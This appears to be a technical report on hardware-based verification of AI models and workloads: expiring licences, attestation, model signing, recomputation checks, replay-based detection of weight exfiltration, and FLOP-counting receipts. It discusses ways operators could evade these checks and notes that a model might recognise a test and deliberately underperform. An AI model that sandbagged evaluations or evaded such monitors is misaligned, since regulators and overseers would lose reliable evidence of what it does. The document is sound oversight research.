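A month after signing a model, an approver may discover that the model gives useful help with building weapons. The approver could publish a list of withdrawn hashes, but the operator controls what data reaches the chip and could withhold the new list. Petrie and colleagues argue that any remote off-switch has this problem because the owner can block the stop signal, and that the only reliable method is an operating licence that expires.

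Every model approval therefore needs an end date, and every secure processor needs a clock that the operator can't turn back. If approvals last 30 days, a model can run for at most 30 days after its approval is withdrawn. Shorter approvals reduce that delay but make operators more dependent on the approver. If approvals last one day, a technical failure or a political dispute at the approver's office could stop every chip by the next day.

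If a model's weights are encrypted, its owner can also restrict where it runs by controlling access to the decryption key. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a key management service releases the key only to a protected environment that has passed attestation. If the owner turns off the service, no new copy of the model can start, although running copies continue. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline until it is needed. However, an attacker who takes over the owner's cloud administrator account could change the release policy and obtain the key. This method also doesn't prevent an owner from running its own model if it already has an unencrypted copy.

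### Ascend-CC

In *ASCEND-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) modified the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A so that the accelerator can check both a model and the order of its operations without trusting the host computer. They were concerned that a dishonest host could deliver the right model but add, remove or reorder operations, for example to copy weights into the output.

The protocol involves a model provider, a user and the untrusted host. It relies on message authentication codes (MACs), fingerprints that only someone with the secret key can compute.

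1. The provider and the user each agree a secret key with the chip.
2. The provider encrypts the weights and the programs that perform the model's operations. It also computes a MAC over the programs in their correct order.
3. The host copies the encrypted model to the chip, chooses a memory address for each program and sends the list of addresses to the user. The user returns one MAC for the addresses and another for the provider's MAC.
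4. When the host tells the chip to start, the chip first cuts off the host's access to the relevant memory. It then checks that the queued tasks point to the listed addresses.
5. The chip decrypts the programs and checks each one, then the whole sequence. It decrypts the weights and runs the model only if everything matches.

In tests, the extra time per inference depended mainly on how much work the model had to do. GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, took 16 per cent longer with an input of 50 tokens but only 0.91 per cent longer with about 2,000. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters took 0.028 per cent longer with 2,000 tokens. These tests processed one request at a time, and Dhar and colleagues expect slightly higher overheads with larger batches.

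The effect on loading time is less clear. GPT-Neo took 50 to 71 per cent longer to load, while Dhar and colleagues report no measurable difference for the Llama models. But an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and even at 6.1 gigabytes per second, decrypting it would take 2.6 seconds, a tenth of the 26 seconds that Llama 3 took to load. Their measured loading time may therefore leave out some of the added time.

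A regulator could not use the protocol unchanged. The MACs prove that the model is the one the provider prepared, but no independent approver signs anything. The published task check covers the addresses of the programs but not of the data they read, so it only partly binds the weights to a graph. The prototype used a single accelerator with 32 gigabytes of memory, too little for a 70-billion-parameter model. A foreign government would also have to trust the key that Huawei puts in each chip.

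### The Future of Life Institute and Mithril demonstration

The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) reports a simpler experiment with hardware already on the market. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, worked with the start-up Mithril Security. In their scenario, a "custodian" owns a valuable model and a "borrower" wants to run it on the borrower's own premises. The borrower should be able to use the model but not copy its weights, and the custodian should be able to measure that use and stop it.

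Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* explains how the software, AIGovTool, works. The custodian ships the borrower a server with no model on it and an Intel processor that supports SGX, an early type of TEE. When the server starts, it sends an attestation to the custodian, which checks the software and then sends the encrypted weights. Before answering each query, the protected program checks with the custodian's server that the borrower has some of its allowance left. If the custodian turns off its own server, the program refuses all further queries. The borrower cannot get around this by cutting the network connection, because the program needs permission for each query.

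The demonstration ran COVIDNet, a small medical-imaging model, and its allowance counted queries instead of FLOP. The Future of Life Institute said the system was not necessarily ready to deploy, because it ran on CPUs and some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. The check also served the model's owner, who wanted to know where the weights were going. A regulator, who wants to know which weights are in use, would need the program to hash the model it received and include the hash in a signed report.

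The institute suggests that the United States could lease advanced models to its allies in this way. The custodian's control would create a diplomatic problem, because an ally that built public services on a leased model would know that the US government could shut those services down.

### Signed catalogues and attested services

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025, and version 1.1 added support for hardware security keys around October. In July 2026 Maruseac described version 1.2 as coming soon. Kaggle, a website where people share models and datasets, has worked with OpenSSF to create a signature when somebody uploads a model and verify it on Kaggle's servers.

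Nvidia signs every model in its NGC catalogue, and its *Model Signature Verification* explains how a customer can check a signature. The customer finds the exact version of the model that a software package uses, such as the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 labelled "bf16-tool-calling-fix". The customer then downloads the model, its signature and Nvidia's certificate, and runs a program that reports an error if the files differ from those Nvidia signed. A valid signature proves that Nvidia published the files, but not that a regulator approved them.

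The customer runs this check on its own computer, which protects the customer from a corrupted download. But an operator that wants to run an unapproved model can skip the check. Maruseac hopes that frameworks such as PyTorch will eventually verify signatures and block any model that fails. This would prevent someone from loading such a model by accident, but an operator could still modify the framework to remove the check unless the chip required an attested version.

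Attested services, such as the private AI services from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil, also report on the software that is running. But this report identifies the model only if the measurement or a separate signed record includes the weights. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) proposes that providers commit to the weights and settings when the TEE starts, so that any change produces a different attestation report. The paper warns that doing this at commercial scale would take significant engineering effort and a key-management system that AI services don't yet have.

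### Why small changes break the match

An exact-match check fails after any alteration, including the harmless ones that operators make routinely. Ascend-CC gives the example of a version of Llama 3 that uses the bfloat16 number format. The Ascend 910A does not support bfloat16, so the software converts the weights to another 16-bit format as it loads them. A secure processor that hashed the memory after this conversion would reject an unmodified copy of the published model.

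| Change | What happens to the weights | Possible remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New file format or layout | Same values in a different order | Convert back and compare, or hash a standard layout | Extra processing when the model loads |
| Quantisation | Rounded to fewer bits | Sign each version, or approve the rounding program | Testing whether rounding affects safety |
| Adapter | Unchanged, but with small extra matrices | Approve each combination of model and adapter | A new decision for every adapter |
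| Fine-tuning | Many or all values change | Approve the result as a new model | Repeating the evaluation |

An adapter customises a model by adding a small set of extra numbers. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, a typical adapter might add two narrow matrices of 8,192 × 16, which together hold about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4 per cent of the original 67 million. Even a small adapter can change how a model behaves, so checking only the large matrix is not enough. The *Trusted Model Environment* design covers both the base model and its adapter with one hash.

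Signing each variant is the simplest remedy, but the number of variants multiplies. A developer that offers a model in four number formats, with three memory layouts and five adapters, has 60 variants to sign. If each were one terabyte, hashing them one after another at 10 gigabytes per second would take less than two hours, but evaluating them could take weeks. The developer could not deploy a new adapter until the approver had finished.

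The alternative is to approve a transformation and keep a signed record each time somebody uses it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) implements this for quantisation. A TEE runs a public program that decrypts the original model, quantises it and hashes both versions. The TEE then publishes a signed statement that the model with the second hash was produced from the model with the first, without revealing either set of weights. The approver needs to review the program only once, but the developer has to perform each conversion in secure hardware, and every verifier has to trace the converted model back to the original approval.

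A receipt shows where a model came from, but someone still has to judge whether a change to it was safe. Schnabl and colleagues compared a version of Llama 3.1 quantised to 4 bits with a 16-bit version. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the quantised model answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly and the 16-bit model 58.9 per cent, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text they could process at once. On a toxicity test of 500 prompts, the quantised model failed 12 times (2.4 per cent) and the 16-bit model 13 times (2.6 per cent). This test is too small to show that quantisation had no effect on safety.

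Fine-tuning can remove the behaviour that the approver tested for. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests binding each new model to the attested version it came from, which it claims would preserve the chain of trust. The resulting record of the model's ancestry would help to trace faults, but approval should not pass automatically to a retrained model.

OpenSSF plans to support such records in version 2 of its standard. A signature file now holds only one claim, so a model that went through many steps could need tens of files. The new version would combine claims in one file, such as "model B is a quantised version of model A" or a test score. Maruseac notes that one proposed format puts each signature on its own line, so somebody could delete a line. A secure processor using that format would have to require certain favourable claims, because a missing unfavourable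 claim might have been deleted.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A model that refuses dangerous requests under one set of instructions may answer them under another. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) addresses this problem for a public agency that uses AI to assess grant applications. The agency signs a public list of hashes for the approved model, scoring criteria, prompt template and software, and puts it in a transparency log. An independent verifier compares the list with the attestation. The agency therefore can't change the criteria later and claim it always used them.

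Approving prompts in advance is feasible for a service with one fixed task, but not for a general chatbot. The *Trusted Model Environment* design instead signs a record that links each output to the model, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the inputs. The record includes private data only as hashes, which the paper describes as revealing nothing about the contents. Unless the system adds secret random data before hashing, that claim is too strong for short messages, because someone can guess the text, hash the guess and compare the hashes.

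Safeguards often depend on other models. *KNOX* covers an agent in which one model plans, another acts and a third judges whether the actions follow the rules. The verifier checks the weights of all three. If it checked only the first two, an operator could replace the judge with a model that approves everything.

Tools and sampling settings matter too. An evaluator may test a model as a chatbot, while the operator lets it run programs and browse the internet. Or the evaluator may ask each question once, while the operator can ask it hundreds of times. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 1 per cent of attempts, a single attempt will probably miss it, but 500 attempts have a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one. An approval could specify the permitted tools and the maximum number of attempts, if the secure processor can observe them.

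Finally, the approver may have been wrong or dishonest. Maruseac points out that nobody can tell from the weights alone whether a model is malicious, so a model with a hidden flaw can receive a valid signature. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, leaves the model's user to decide whether to trust the person or organisation making the claim. The user then checks the signature, and trusts them less in future if the claim turns out to be false. This may work among companies that deal with each other repeatedly, but it is weaker protection when one bad approval could cause serious harm.

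### Evaluations that hide both the model and the test

An approval would be more credible if others could verify the test behind it. But developers don't want to hand their weights to a tester, and testers don't want developers to see the questions, because a developer could train the model to pass that test. Secure hardware can run the evaluation while keeping both the weights and the questions secret.

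In the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues, a TEE starts from a public software image and creates an encryption key. The developer and the tester each check the TEE's attestation. The developer then uploads the encrypted model, and the tester uploads the encrypted questions and scoring program. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area that stops either side's code from interfering with the measurements, and releases only the overall result. It signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model and the test, then publishes the statement in a transparency log.

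A second TEE serves the model to users. It downloads the statement, hashes the weights that the developer loads, and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the statement. Each reply comes with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the test result. A user who receives a harmful reply can show it to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

Releasing only a score protects the weights well. A test with 500 right-or-wrong questions has 501 possible scores, so a score can reveal about nine bits, while the quantised model contained roughly 32 billion. But nobody outside the TEE can read the answers to learn why a model failed, or whether it passed for the wrong reasons.

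The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on CPUs in Amazon's cloud and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE, 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. The ratio of 21.7 in the paper's summary compares the GPU with CPUs outside a TEE. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on secure GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times. Nvidia later measured losses of up to 7.5 per cent on Blackwell, which suggests that the overhead could be far lower.

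Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware manufacturer, which in the prototype was Amazon. Rival governments could repeat the evaluation on several manufacturers' hardware, and each could rely on the result from the manufacturer it trusted. But every extra system receives a copy of the model and the test, so a flaw in any one system could expose both.

Keeping the test questions secret prevents a developer from training a model on those exact questions, but a capable model might still recognise that it is being tested and deliberately perform badly. A developer could also train it to do so. Petrie and colleagues consider this a very difficult open problem. They think secure processors could plausibly verify that no such training took place, but that it would also be very difficult to do this without revealing how the developer trained the model.

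## Checking that the chip ran what was declared

Even with an approved model and a complete workload description, an operator could declare that its chips are answering questions with that model while they train a different one. Petrie and Aarne describe two ways for the secure processor to check whether a declaration is true. It can read the kernels that the accelerator receives, which works only if the accelerator is trustworthy, or it can repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the results.

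Reading the kernels takes little computing power by comparison and covers every operation. The secure processor translates each kernel into an entry in the compute graph and assumes that the accelerator carried it out. However, the processor needs a reliable view of the kernels, and the accelerator has to execute them as sent. A domestic regulator might trust the accelerator to do so, but a rival government probably would not.

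Recomputation requires less trust in the accelerator. For each operation in the sample, the secure processor reads the inputs from memory, repeats the calculation and compares its result with the accelerator's. But matching results do not rule out extra work between the declared operations, so the verifier still needs an upper bound on how much the chip could have computed in the time available.

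### The chance of catching a false operation

Petrie and Aarne suggest a secure processor that can keep up with one streaming multiprocessor, the basic computing unit of an Nvidia GPU. A Blackwell chip has 192 of them, so the processor could repeat at most 1/192, or about 0.5 per cent, of the chip's work.

Suppose the processor checks each operation with probability *p*, and the operator falsifies *n* operations. The processor misses any one of them with probability 1 − *p*. If it chooses independently each time, it misses all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that it catches at least one is therefore:

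P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| False operations | Chance of catching at least one, *p* = 1/192 | Chance of catching at least one, *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 41% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

The last column matters because 1/192 is an upper bound on the rate. The real rate would be lower because the processor also has to move data, compute hashes and do its other jobs.

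A chip running the transformer block from the section on formats executes about 600 kernels per second. If the operator falsified 1 per cent of them, or six per second, the processor, checking at the 1/192 rate, would have a 99 per cent chance of catching one within two and a half minutes. Random checks that work as intended are therefore more than enough to expose a hidden training run that lasts for weeks. However, like random checks on network traffic, they are very unlikely to catch a single altered result.

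The processor can also check an operation by recomputing only part of its result. The largest multiplication in that block takes 3.3 × 10^12 FLOP, which would occupy the secure processor for more than half a second. But the result contains about 200 million numbers, and recomputing any one of them takes only 16,384 FLOP. If 5 per cent of the numbers are wrong, 100 random checks will find an error 99.4 per cent of the time, using one two-millionth of the computation. But 100 checks will almost certainly miss the errors if only one number in a million is wrong.

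### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the operator can't predict which operations the processor will check. The processor therefore needs a secure source of random numbers, and should choose which operations to check only after the accelerator has committed to its result, for example by submitting a hash of it. If the operator can predict the choices, the chance of detection falls to zero, however many operations are false.

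The processor must also read the data that the accelerator actually used, which is hard to guarantee from a network card. If an operator substitutes inputs and outputs that agree with each other, every check will pass. Petrie and Aarne leave open how hard it would be to falsify a whole compute graph if the memory reads were unreliable but the network traffic was genuine. Ideally, each false operation would make the deception harder, so that a single change to the memory readings could not defeat all the checks. They suggest investigating whether a processor in the memory stack or on the accelerator would give much better protection.

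The third assumption is that the processor selects each operation for checking independently of the others. Suppose it instead picks one period in every 192 at random and checks everything in it. It still checks 1/192 of the work on average, but if all 1,000 false operations fall within one period, the chance of catching any of them is about 0.5 per cent instead of 99.5 per cent. Spreading the checks over time and across all the chips avoids this problem.

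Some operations may be impossible for the secure processor to repeat. If a result depends on something inside the accelerator that is untrusted or that the processor can't read, the processor has nothing to compare the result with.

### Freivalds' test

A verifier with little computing power can check a matrix multiplication, because confirming the answer takes far less work than finding it. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a method for this in 1977. To check whether *AB* = *C*, the verifier picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones, calculates *Br*, multiplies the result by *A*, and compares the answer with *Cr*.

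Take *A* = [1 2; 3 4] and *B* = [5 6; 7 8], where semicolons separate rows. The true product is [19 22; 43 50]. Suppose the accelerator returns [19 22; 43 51].

- With *r* = (1, 1), *Br* is (11, 15) and *A*(*Br*) is (41, 93). But *Cr* is (41, 94), which exposes the error.
- With *r* = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), and the error escapes.

Two of the four possible vectors expose this error. A random vector misses any wrong answer at most half the time, so the chance that ten independent random vectors all miss it is at most 1 in 1,024.

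For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the multiplication takes 137 billion FLOP and one round of the test takes about 100 million, or 1/1,365 as much. Counting only arithmetic, a processor with 1/192 of the chip's capacity could test every such multiplication seven times, instead of repeating one multiplication in 192.

Moving the data is the harder part. The test has to read all three matrices, which take up about 100 megabytes at 16 bits per number. A chip working at 10^15 FLOP per second finishes the multiplication in 0.14 milliseconds, so testing every multiplication would mean reading about 730 gigabytes per second, or about a quarter of an H100's memory bandwidth. A network card that reads the memory over a PCIe link at 128 gigabytes per second could test at most about one multiplication in six, even if the link carried nothing else. Freivalds' test is therefore best suited to a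 secure processor close to the memory.

Rounding also weakens the test, because its guarantee holds for exact arithmetic and accelerators round every result. If the entries of *C* lie between 1 and 2 in the bfloat16 format, rounding changes each by up to 0.004. Adding half of a row's 4,096 entries then produces a typical error of about 0.1, so the test would miss a change of 0.05 to one entry, although a direct spot check of that entry would detect it. A processor could use Freivalds' test to look for large or widespread errors and spot checks to examine individual values more closely.

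### Why two honest runs can give different results

Computers store most numbers in AI models with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Accelerators frequently change the order in which they add numbers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that the order often depends on how many requests the chip is processing together, which varies with demand. The order also differs between types of GPU, versions of the software and ways of dividing a model among chips. In some mixture-of-experts models, other people's requests in the same batch can also affect which experts process a token.

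These differences are tiny at first, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. That choice then affects all the later text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab sent the same input to a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different replies.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025) also presents a remedy. Its kernels add numbers in the same order however many requests the chip processes together, so identical hardware and software always give identical results. A verifier with the same set-up could then demand an exact match. The kernels made inference slower, and in one test, generating 1,000 replies with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary, because real services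 use several types of GPU and their own kernels. A secure processor with a different design would also have to imitate the accelerator's order of additions and its rounding to get the same answer.

Without exact matches, the checker has to accept any result within a tolerance. A narrow tolerance causes false alarms. If 100,000 chips each run 600 kernels per second and the processors check one in 192, they make about 310,000 checks per second. Even if an honest result fails only once in a million checks, there will be about 27,000 false alarms a day. A wider tolerance reduces false alarms but lets small alterations through.

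The processor could instead wait for several mismatches on the same chip before it raises an alarm. If it waits for three, the chance of detecting 1,000 false operations falls from 99.5 to about 89 per cent. This reduction matters little when the cheating continues, because mismatches keep accumulating.

### Checking which model produced a reply

A verifier can also re-run whole replies on a separate computer that it trusts. This is faster than generating them because the text already exists, so the model can process all its tokens in one pass. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput gain at three to five times. The verifier needs the model's weights, so checking a secret model requires a computer that neither side can misuse, such as the small, jointly secured clusters proposed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

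One method compares the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while producing each token. Storing them all would take too much space. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the final layer's activations for 100,000 long queries to a 70-billion-parameter model would fill 6.7 terabytes. The paper's system keeps only the 128 largest values for every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes. The verifier re-runs the model on the text and accepts the record if its own values are close enough to the recorded ones.

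Ong and colleagues chose the largest values because rounding affects them least. In 2,000 test queries, the exponent, which sets a number's approximate size, matched exactly for 99.5 per cent of the top 128 values but for only 91.5 per cent of all 4,096. They tested three models with about 8 to 10 billion parameters on different GPUs and attention kernels. The system detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. These laboratory results don't rule out a small error rate, which would matter in a service that makes millions of checks. Karvonen and colleagues found that the system's fixed thresholds failed to detect subtler changes, such as quantisation.

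*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a practical use of *TOPLOC* in training a reasoning model, which relied on replies generated by untrusted computers around the world. Validators checked randomly chosen batches up to 100 times faster than the computers had generated them, rewarding valid work and penalising invalid work. Contributors didn't know which batches the validators would check, so they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

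Activation records have a more basic weakness, since they show only that the declared model could have processed the text. The provider might have produced the text some other way and run the model over it afterwards.

Karvonen and colleagues address this with Token-DiFR, which checks the choice of each token. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and many services add random noise to the scores and choose the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that determines the whole random sequence. A verifier who has the seed can reproduce the noise and work out which token the model should have chosen. The suspicion score for each token is:

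gap = (verifier's highest total) − (verifier's total for the provider's token)

If both parties choose the same token, the gap is zero. Suppose the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "river" and 7.30 for "stream". A reply containing "stream" has a gap of 0.01, which rounding could explain. A token with a total of 4.10 has a gap of 3.21, which is much harder to explain by rounding. In honest runs, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens to look for a pattern.

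Tests of Token-DiFR used three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and generated about a million tokens in each of nine configurations. Some configurations were honest but used different GPUs or software, while others had a deliberate fault. Token-DiFR separated 4-bit quantised models from honest ones almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Smaller changes, such as compressing the model's stored working data to 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The provider does no extra computation but must share its seeds and sampling method.

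The results were weaker for the largest model when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPUs. In that case, the basic score could not reliably detect a small increase in sampling randomness, but a variant that gives more weight to rare large gaps could. One honest software package differed from the others about as much as a deliberate fault did, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main baseline. The error rates are therefore meaningful only once someone has decided which software counts as honest. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, the method detected every fault in all three models.

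The second method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations with a random projection and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation. It sends 25 to 75 per cent less data than *TOPLOC* for the same accuracy, but it can't check the sampling either. Neither DiFR method has yet been tested on speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check.

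The same replay can limit theft of a model's weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls the server and hides the weights in ordinary replies. A gateway logs every prompt, reply and seed, and an isolated server re-runs a random sample. The attacker can then use only tokens that rounding might plausibly have produced. In the paper's experiments, there was more than one such token at about 2 per cent of positions, and usually there were two. In a simple model, that allows about 0.02 bits of hidden data per token, compared with about 17 bits for a free choice from 130,000 tokens.

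For a model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that the check leaves less than 0.5 per cent of the original capacity for hidden data, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200. However, they give a false-positive rate below 1 per cent in their summary and 0.01 per cent in their list of contributions. If the rate applies to each token, the first figure means fewer than 10,000 false alarms per million tokens and the second means 100.

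Their security proof also assumes trustworthy logs, an honest checking server and no other way for data to leave the building. A company worried about hackers can try to meet these conditions itself, but if the operator is the suspect, meeting them would require an interlock and a checking computer outside its control. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) continues this research with statistical methods that let a monitor examine the evidence continuously while keeping the false alarm rate under control.

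Even a perfect check of this kind covers only the replies the verifier receives. It can show that the approved model wrote them, but it can't detect the chip training another model between requests if that training sends out no text.

### Re-running parts of a training run

Repeating a whole training run to check it would double the computation. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a method that needs less. Each chip occasionally hashes the weights in its memory and stores the hash where the chip's owner can't change it. The developer keeps the full snapshots of the weights, along with the training data, code and settings. Inspectors later read the hashes from a sample of chips and ask the developer for the matching snapshots. They then re-run some of the training between one snapshot and the next to see whether the declared data and code produce the second snapshot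 from the first.

Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 100 of them. Re-running ten random segments finds at least one false segment about 65 per cent of the time, and re-running 30 raises this to 96 per cent. If only one segment is false, re-running 30 has a 3 per cent chance of finding it. Repeating 1 per cent of a 10^25 FLOP run would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 GPUs about three days if each GPU ran at 40 per cent of a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second.

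The developer also has to store a lot of data. For a 70-billion-parameter model, 1,000 snapshots of the weights alone would fill 140 terabytes, and restarting training exactly requires other data that the training program keeps for each weight.

Shavit built on proof-of-learning, a method Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 for developers to prove that they had trained a model. Other researchers soon forged training records that passed the method's checks and took less work to produce than real training. This was possible partly because the checks have to tolerate rounding differences. Small differences grow as training continues, and a tolerance wide enough to allow for them leaves room for invented steps.

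Later work has tried to close these gaps. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), relied on a model's tendency to do slightly better on data it has just seen. A verifier can test whether each snapshot shows this effect for the data that the developer says came just before it. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), had the trainer calculate at higher precision and record how it rounded borderline numbers. An auditor with a different type of GPU could then repeat those rounding decisions and get identical weights. They demonstrated this on an image classifier and a small version of GPT-2, both thousands of times smaller than today's leading models.

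*Verifying International Agreements on AI* still lists detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-runs as an open problem. Re-running also exposes the developer's secrets to whoever does it. Petrie and Aarne warn that manual audits could take skilled engineers a long time, especially if developers use very different methods. They suggest that the developer could either keep the logs on site unless there is an incident or release them after a delay, when the secrets are less valuable.

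### What a zero-knowledge proof would cost

A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs, in this case the model's weights. The prover first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash and ties the prover to particular weights. The prover then produces a proof that those weights gave the stated result. The verifier doesn't have to trust the chip, its manufacturer or the enclosure.

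The obstacle is the time needed to produce the proof. Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds to prove one pass through LLaMA-2-13B with a system called zkLLM, plus 986 seconds for the commitment. Ong and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as the time needed to validate the proof, but zkLLM's developers say that generating one takes less than 15 minutes, which supports Karvonen and colleagues' reading. ZKTorch, a more general system, needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

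The table compares these costs for a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion parameters. The first two rows are rough estimates for one H100 handling a single request.

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Generating the reply | About 17 seconds |
| Re-running the finished reply in one pass | About 0.1 seconds |
| One zkLLM proof | About 13 minutes |
| A separate zkLLM proof for every token | About 18 days |

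The 18-day figure is common in the literature but probably too high. A prover could wait until the reply was complete and prove a single pass over the whole text, as the replay methods do. It should also need only one commitment per model, not one per token. But even if a 13-minute proof covered all 2,000 tokens, it would take about 6,000 times as long as re-running them. Most of these systems also require engineers to translate the model into a restricted form of arithmetic, which can reduce its quality and rules out the fast software that services normally use.

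Proofs of training are further from practical use. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and a modern language model is thousands of times larger.

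## Adding up receipts into a claim about a whole workload

Even a secure processor that has confirmed every operation on its own chip can't determine how large the whole job is, because one chip's share of a huge training run looks like ordinary matrix multiplication. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who owns a data centre and reports that 80 per cent of it serves users and 20 per cent trains models, when all of it is working on one training run. A cloud provider might notice this from the network connections, but would be less likely to catch a developer who reports successive stages of one large run as unrelated training runs. The proposed solution is to attach the record of computation to the data, so that the record follows the weights wherever they go.

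### What a receipt contains

A receipt describes how a chip produced one piece of data. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, it records which data the chip processed, what the chip did with them and how much computation this took. The data can be anything one chip passes to another, such as gradients, part of the weights or a finished reply. The receipt must also include a hash of the result, because otherwise an operator could attach the receipt to different data.

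A verifier can trace a finished model back to its random initial weights by following each receipt to the ones before it. If the receipts lead back only to weights that were already trained, the total omits the computation used to train them.

Secure processors can combine receipts before anyone outside reads them. Suppose chips A, B and C contributed 4 × 10^20, 3 × 10^20 and 2 × 10^20 FLOP to an intermediate result K. One processor can reduce this to "K took 9 × 10^20 FLOP", and then to "K was produced with less than 10^21 FLOP". The second statement hides the number of chips, the division of work and the exact total. Both sides have to agree on the threshold in advance, because a verifier who could ask about any threshold could determine the total to one part in a million with about 20 yes-or-no answers.

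Reducing the receipts to totals too early can cause double counting. Two versions of a model might each have taken 3 × 10^20 FLOP to train, including 2 × 10^20 for a base model they share. If the developer averages their weights to make a new model, adding the two totals gives 6 × 10^20 FLOP, but the true figure is 4 × 10^20 because the base model was trained only once. Petrie and Aarne therefore attach a signed certificate with the detailed log to data that leaves the cluster, so that a later processor can identify the shared part.

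Receipts could similarly put an upper limit on the amount of training data. If the receipts also contain hashes of the data, the developer can later prove to an auditor exactly which data it used, although the auditor would have to see the data.

### Counting FLOP across many chips

Petrie and Aarne's method counts every FLOP that could have influenced a piece of data, whichever chip performed it. They assume that each interlock has an accurate count of the FLOP its own chip has performed since it was turned on.

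1. The operator turns off every accelerator for long enough to clear its memory, then turns it on again.
2. Each interlock generates a new session ID and sets its own FLOP count to zero.
3. When a chip sends data to another chip, its interlock sends its entire log first, as a prefix. The log has a separate count for each source.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sources that are missing from its own log. If a source is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

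The total for any piece of data is the sum of the counts in its log. For a source *s*, the rule in the last step is:

new count for *s* = max(own count for *s*, received count for *s*)

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. The last column shows what happens if each chip keeps only one running total and adds every total it receives.

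| Event | A's log | B's log | Single running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | Empty | A has 2,000 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000 | B has 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | B has 3,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A has 5,000 |

The logs give the correct total of 3,000. The single counter reaches 5,000 because it counts A's work twice, and one more exchange in each direction would bring it to 13,000 even if the chips did no more computation. Keeping the higher of two counter totals instead of adding them would fix this example but fail in others. If two chips each performed 1,000 FLOP and sent their results to a third, the third would record 1,000 instead of 2,000.

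Session IDs have to change at every restart for a similar reason. If a chip performed 5,000 FLOP, restarted under the same ID and performed another 4,000, the other chips would keep the higher count of 5,000 and miss the new work.

The method doesn't need a central computer to collect the counts, so it keeps working if some chips go offline. Late or duplicate messages do no harm either, since an old count never replaces a higher one.

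The total is usually too high because it includes everything a chip has done since its last restart, even unrelated work. An operator who wants an accurate figure has to restart the chips between jobs. But the total may also be too low, as Petrie and Aarne point out. Suppose 100 chips try to generate useful examples of reasoning, and only ten succeed and pass on their results. The log omits the work of the other 90, although the developer needed all 100 attempts to get the ten examples.

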